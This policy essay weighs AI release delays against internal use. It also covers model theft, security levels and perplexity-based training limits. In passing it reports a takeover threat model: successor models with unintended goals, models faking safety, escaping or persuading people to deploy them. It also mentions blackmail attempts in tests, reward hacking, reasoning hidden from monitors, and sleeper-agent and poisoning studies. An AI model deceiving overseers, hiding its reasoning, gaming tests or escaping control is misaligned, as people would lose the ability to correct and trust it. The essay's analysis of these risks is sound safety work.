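The gap will probably widen, most of all in AI research and cybersecurity, where companies have the strongest reasons to withhold capability. Because research is now faster, even the same delay before release would hide more progress. OpenAI's November perplexity figures also provide a little direct evidence. As thezvi notes, they show its next internal model some way ahead of GPT-6.2. That model may still need months of post-training, so the figures are better evidence of what is coming than of what staff can already do with it.

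A rival's release could reverse the trend for a while. Once customers can buy an equally good model elsewhere, the leader loses sales by withholding its own and protects much less by doing so.

### The case against delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from about June 2026 by the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), recommends against delaying a release unless the company also slows development and internal use. Delaying only the release widens the gap between public and internal models by whatever progress the company makes in the meantime. The gap stays the same if the company also stops improving its internal models.

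The post's main argument is about AI takeover, and it simplifies the path there to two repeating steps. First, a company uses a model internally for AI research that helps build a stronger successor. Then it releases the successor. If the successor has the goal of taking over and is able to, it does. Otherwise, the company uses it to help build the next model.

Intervention has to come before the successor is built, even though the catastrophe happens at release, because the successor gets its goals from a process that the earlier model already controls. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, whose goals nobody intended. By December, company and government leaders follow Agent-5's advice. One of its descendants kills everyone in 2030, so a safety test shortly before then would come years too late. The same reasoning applies if the first model secretly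 serves a few people instead of its own goals.

The post gives several reasons why a company's plan to test the successor, find the problem and never release it would probably fail. A model capable of taking over could pretend to be safe, or outmanoeuvre the people arguing against its release. Competition would make its abilities hard to give up, and the model could escape, or someone could steal it and run it elsewhere.

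Delaying a release also has drawbacks. If the public sees only old models, AI may advance faster than society can understand it and respond. Fewer people have the strongest tools, which concentrates power. Outside researchers can't study the better models or use them in safety work, and the public can't use them as tools that might help people reason and coordinate.

The post also considers arguments for delaying release. For misuse, such as help with biological weapons, the effect of delay is probably good in the short term, unclear over one to five years and probably bad after that. A company could keep the gap between its internal and public models wide on purpose, to give defenders as large an advantage as possible. That would be expensive and require a lot of discipline, and a sudden jump in public capability could then come when society has had no practice with smaller ones.

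According to the post, faster AI research is "plausibly the biggest downside" of release. Competitors could use a released model in their own research or train on its outputs, which would bring dangerous models sooner and shrink the leader's advantage. The suggested remedy is to block these uses, as Fable 5 does. But this undercuts the post's argument, because it leaves the gap widest in AI research, where the post considers a hidden advantage most dangerous.

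The recommendation matters for regulation because a duty that starts only at release, such as California's requirement to publish a report on each model, makes internal use more attractive relative to release. Liability for harm could do the same, since a model used only internally rarely harms anyone directly. The post suggests, with little confidence, that such policies may do more harm than good overall.

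The Hugging Face break-in soon afterwards supported the central point, since no rule about releases would have stopped it.

The post is less convincing on Mythos Preview, which it tentatively says Anthropic should have released soon after training. That would have let any criminal pay to use the first model that completed AISI's simulated network attack. The claim that society needs access to respond is also too strong. Most central bankers and security agencies couldn't use Mythos Preview, but they reacted within weeks to what Anthropic and AISI had published about it. Access would have taught them more, but a company can publish test results without releasing the model.

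### Too unsafe to release, or to train

Many of the employees in Mills's report instead think some models are too unsafe to release to the public. Part of their worry comes from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. The model learns whatever behavior passes them, which can include getting around a safety rule, and stronger models find more ways to do this. Companies have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this behavior, but that doesn't work if the model hides its reasoning. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

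Releasing a strong model makes it more dangerous because millions of people can then use it and connect it to their systems, where the developer can't watch everything it does. The developer can switch the model off later, but that won't undo an attack that has already happened.

The argument for refusing some releases predates these models. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, June 2025) argued that models were approaching the risk thresholds that companies had set for themselves. One of its examples was Claude Opus 4, which had tried to blackmail people in tests. The paper called for governments, academics and civil society to help decide what was safe enough. Companies have since sold much stronger models without a known catastrophe, so a refusal based on those early warnings might have been premature. That record is less reassuring about models that their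 own developers struggle to control.

Some insiders go further and want companies to stop training new models. This is more consistent than keeping an uncontrollable model internal, where it may have access to the company's code, chips and training process. Anthropic acknowledged in its reply to Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". *Beware delaying public deployment* agrees in a footnote that a model too risky for any use might also be too risky to train, because it could escape or persuade people to deploy it.

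The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their dispute depends largely on whether misuse or sabotage by the model is the greater danger. Misuse grows with the number of people who can use a model, so keeping it internal helps if it obeys its users and some of those users are criminals. The danger of sabotage depends on which systems the model can reach, and an internal model can reach more of the important ones. The employees' most serious complaint, that companies can't control these models in tests, is a reason to restrict internal use at least as much as release.

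Stopping could also deprive society of medical and scientific results that stronger models might produce. A company that stopped alone would leave the work to its rivals, which could be less careful. This is why more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the means to slow development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). They didn't ask for an immediate halt.

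Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that "we have to shut the labs down" if their models prove unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. But he called such fears a distraction and opposed regulation based on them. Nvidia sells the labs their chips, so he has a lot to lose if they stop.

### Theft and sabotage

Delaney and Acharya add the danger of theft, which exists whether or not anyone plans to release the model. In 2025 the largest training runs cost almost $1 billion and needed chips that US export controls were meant to keep from China. Stealing a finished model could be much cheaper. A government that wanted to reach the frontier, not just stay close behind it, would have to steal an internal model before its release.

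The research organisation RAND defines five security levels, from protection against hobby hackers (level 1) to protection against the world's most capable attackers (level 5). In 2025 Google said its security for Gemini 2.5 was in line with level 2. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly level 3 in 2026. Security at that level should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees but not a determined state.

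Companies have also made simpler mistakes. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, on the day Anthropic launched its programme for defenders.

An internal model may also be untrustworthy. Someone who broke in could tamper with it instead of copying it. Delaney and Acharya cite a 2023 study in which as few as 100 poisoned training examples were enough to manipulate a model's output. They also cite a 2024 experiment that produced "sleeper agents", models that passed safety tests but misbehaved under a particular condition. If a company uses such a model to train the next one, the fault could spread to every later generation. Ordinary training can also produce bad behaviour.

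A model that is held back can still be stolen, because the weights are on the company's computers whether or not it sells access. Holding the model back also makes the theft more valuable, since the thief gets something that nobody else can buy. Selling access through an online service reduces that advantage without handing over the weights, although it may require copies in more data centres, which gives thieves more places to steal them from.

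Delaney and Acharya think testing before release is good, and they don't conclude that companies should release models faster. They want the US government to learn more about internal models and help protect them. They doubt that the market will provide this protection, because strong security is expensive and slows research. Some security work, such as repairing shared software, also benefits competitors that didn't pay for it.

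### Between release and secrecy

Several proposals avoid a simple choice between selling a model and hiding it. They deal with different harms.

| Proposal | Harm it reduces | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sell results without open access | Misuse by customers, copying by rivals | Theft, faults in internal use, concentration of power |
| Give access in stages | Attacks before defenders are ready | Faults in internal use, unequal protection |
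| Protect internal models better | Theft and sabotage by outsiders | Misuse by the company itself |
| Release before using for AI research | Hidden acceleration, concentration of power | Misuse by customers, faster progress by rivals |
| Limit training | Most dangers of stronger models, while the limit holds | Dangers of existing models, progress that the limit doesn't measure |

Some insiders favour **selling results without open access**, through products for business, science or mathematics. A drug company, for example, could submit a problem and receive an answer, but could not use the model for anything else. This would bring in revenue and spread some of the benefits, but outsiders could hardly study a model available only through one narrow product. Business Today adds that researchers see risks even in internal testing and use, which this proposal would not address.

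**Staged access** uses the time before release. Delaney and Acharya call this time an "adaptation buffer", in which security companies can repair flaws before attackers get an equally good model. Anthropic tried staged access with Project Glasswing. The buffer helps only if defenders use it, and the long list of unpatched flaws suggests that some couldn't. Each partner also gives thieves another way to reach the model, as the breach through a contractor showed. According to a guess in the AI Futures post, giving a few partners access misses most of the benefits of a public release.

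*Closing the AI Security Gap* proposes stronger security, at roughly RAND's level 4, for internal models that are riskier than a company's best product. These include versions without safeguards and "model organisms", which researchers train to behave badly in order to study the results. The company would first need a full list of its internal models, and some of them may never go through a risk test, according to the essay. Stronger security would slow staff down, so a company racing its competitors has reason to put it off.

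The AI Futures post also suggests that companies reverse their usual order and release models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before using them for their own research. Outsiders would then see such a model before it could speed up work on its successor. Anthropic's new 14-day wait before using a model for capability research is a small step in this direction, but it doesn't require Anthropic to release anything first. Few companies would volunteer to release first, because competitors could then use the model for research before their own staff could.

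**Limits on training** apply earliest. In September Pachocki argued that voluntary slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). On 22 November he proposed more specifically, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), that developers compare their base models by perplexity and agree on levels that nobody will pass until safety methods improve.

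The measure is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those scores mean that the models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37% and 40%.

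Small improvements can bring large changes in ability. OpenAI gave its models open mathematical problems for over a year before one, at about 0.76 (a typical probability of 47%), began to produce important results. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability passes 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could bring a rush of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

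Under his proposal, developers would stop at an agreed level until they reached a specific safety milestone, such as a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He also wants shared rules for testing these models by the time anyone first uses them, whether internally or in a product. If a limit held the leader back while public models caught up, the gap would shrink.

The measure has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki lists himself. It largely misses gains from post-training, so GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, as thezvi notes, even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements but doesn't specify which.

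Companies also split text into tokens differently. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its scores. Suppose a model scores 0.91 on a text that its company splits into 1,000 tokens. If another company splits the same text into 1,300 tokens and its model predicts the whole text equally well, that model scores 0.91 × 1,000 / 1,300 = 0.70. A model no better than GPT-4 would then seem to have reached the level that worries Pachocki.

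Developers could solve this problem by dividing by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on how they split it. Microsoft has already been able to compare its MAI-2 Base model directly with OpenAI's, because it uses OpenAI's method of splitting text and got permission to use OpenAI's test set. MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had published no such figure when thezvi wrote about the proposal. He thinks securities law may be part of the reason, since the company is in a restricted period after its share sale that lasts until 14 December.

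Agreeing on a limit will be harder than measuring models against it. A limit would bind the company with the best base model first, while rivals could keep training until they caught up to it. The leader would lose part of its lead, so it would have good reason to insist that every serious competitor sign before it stopped training.
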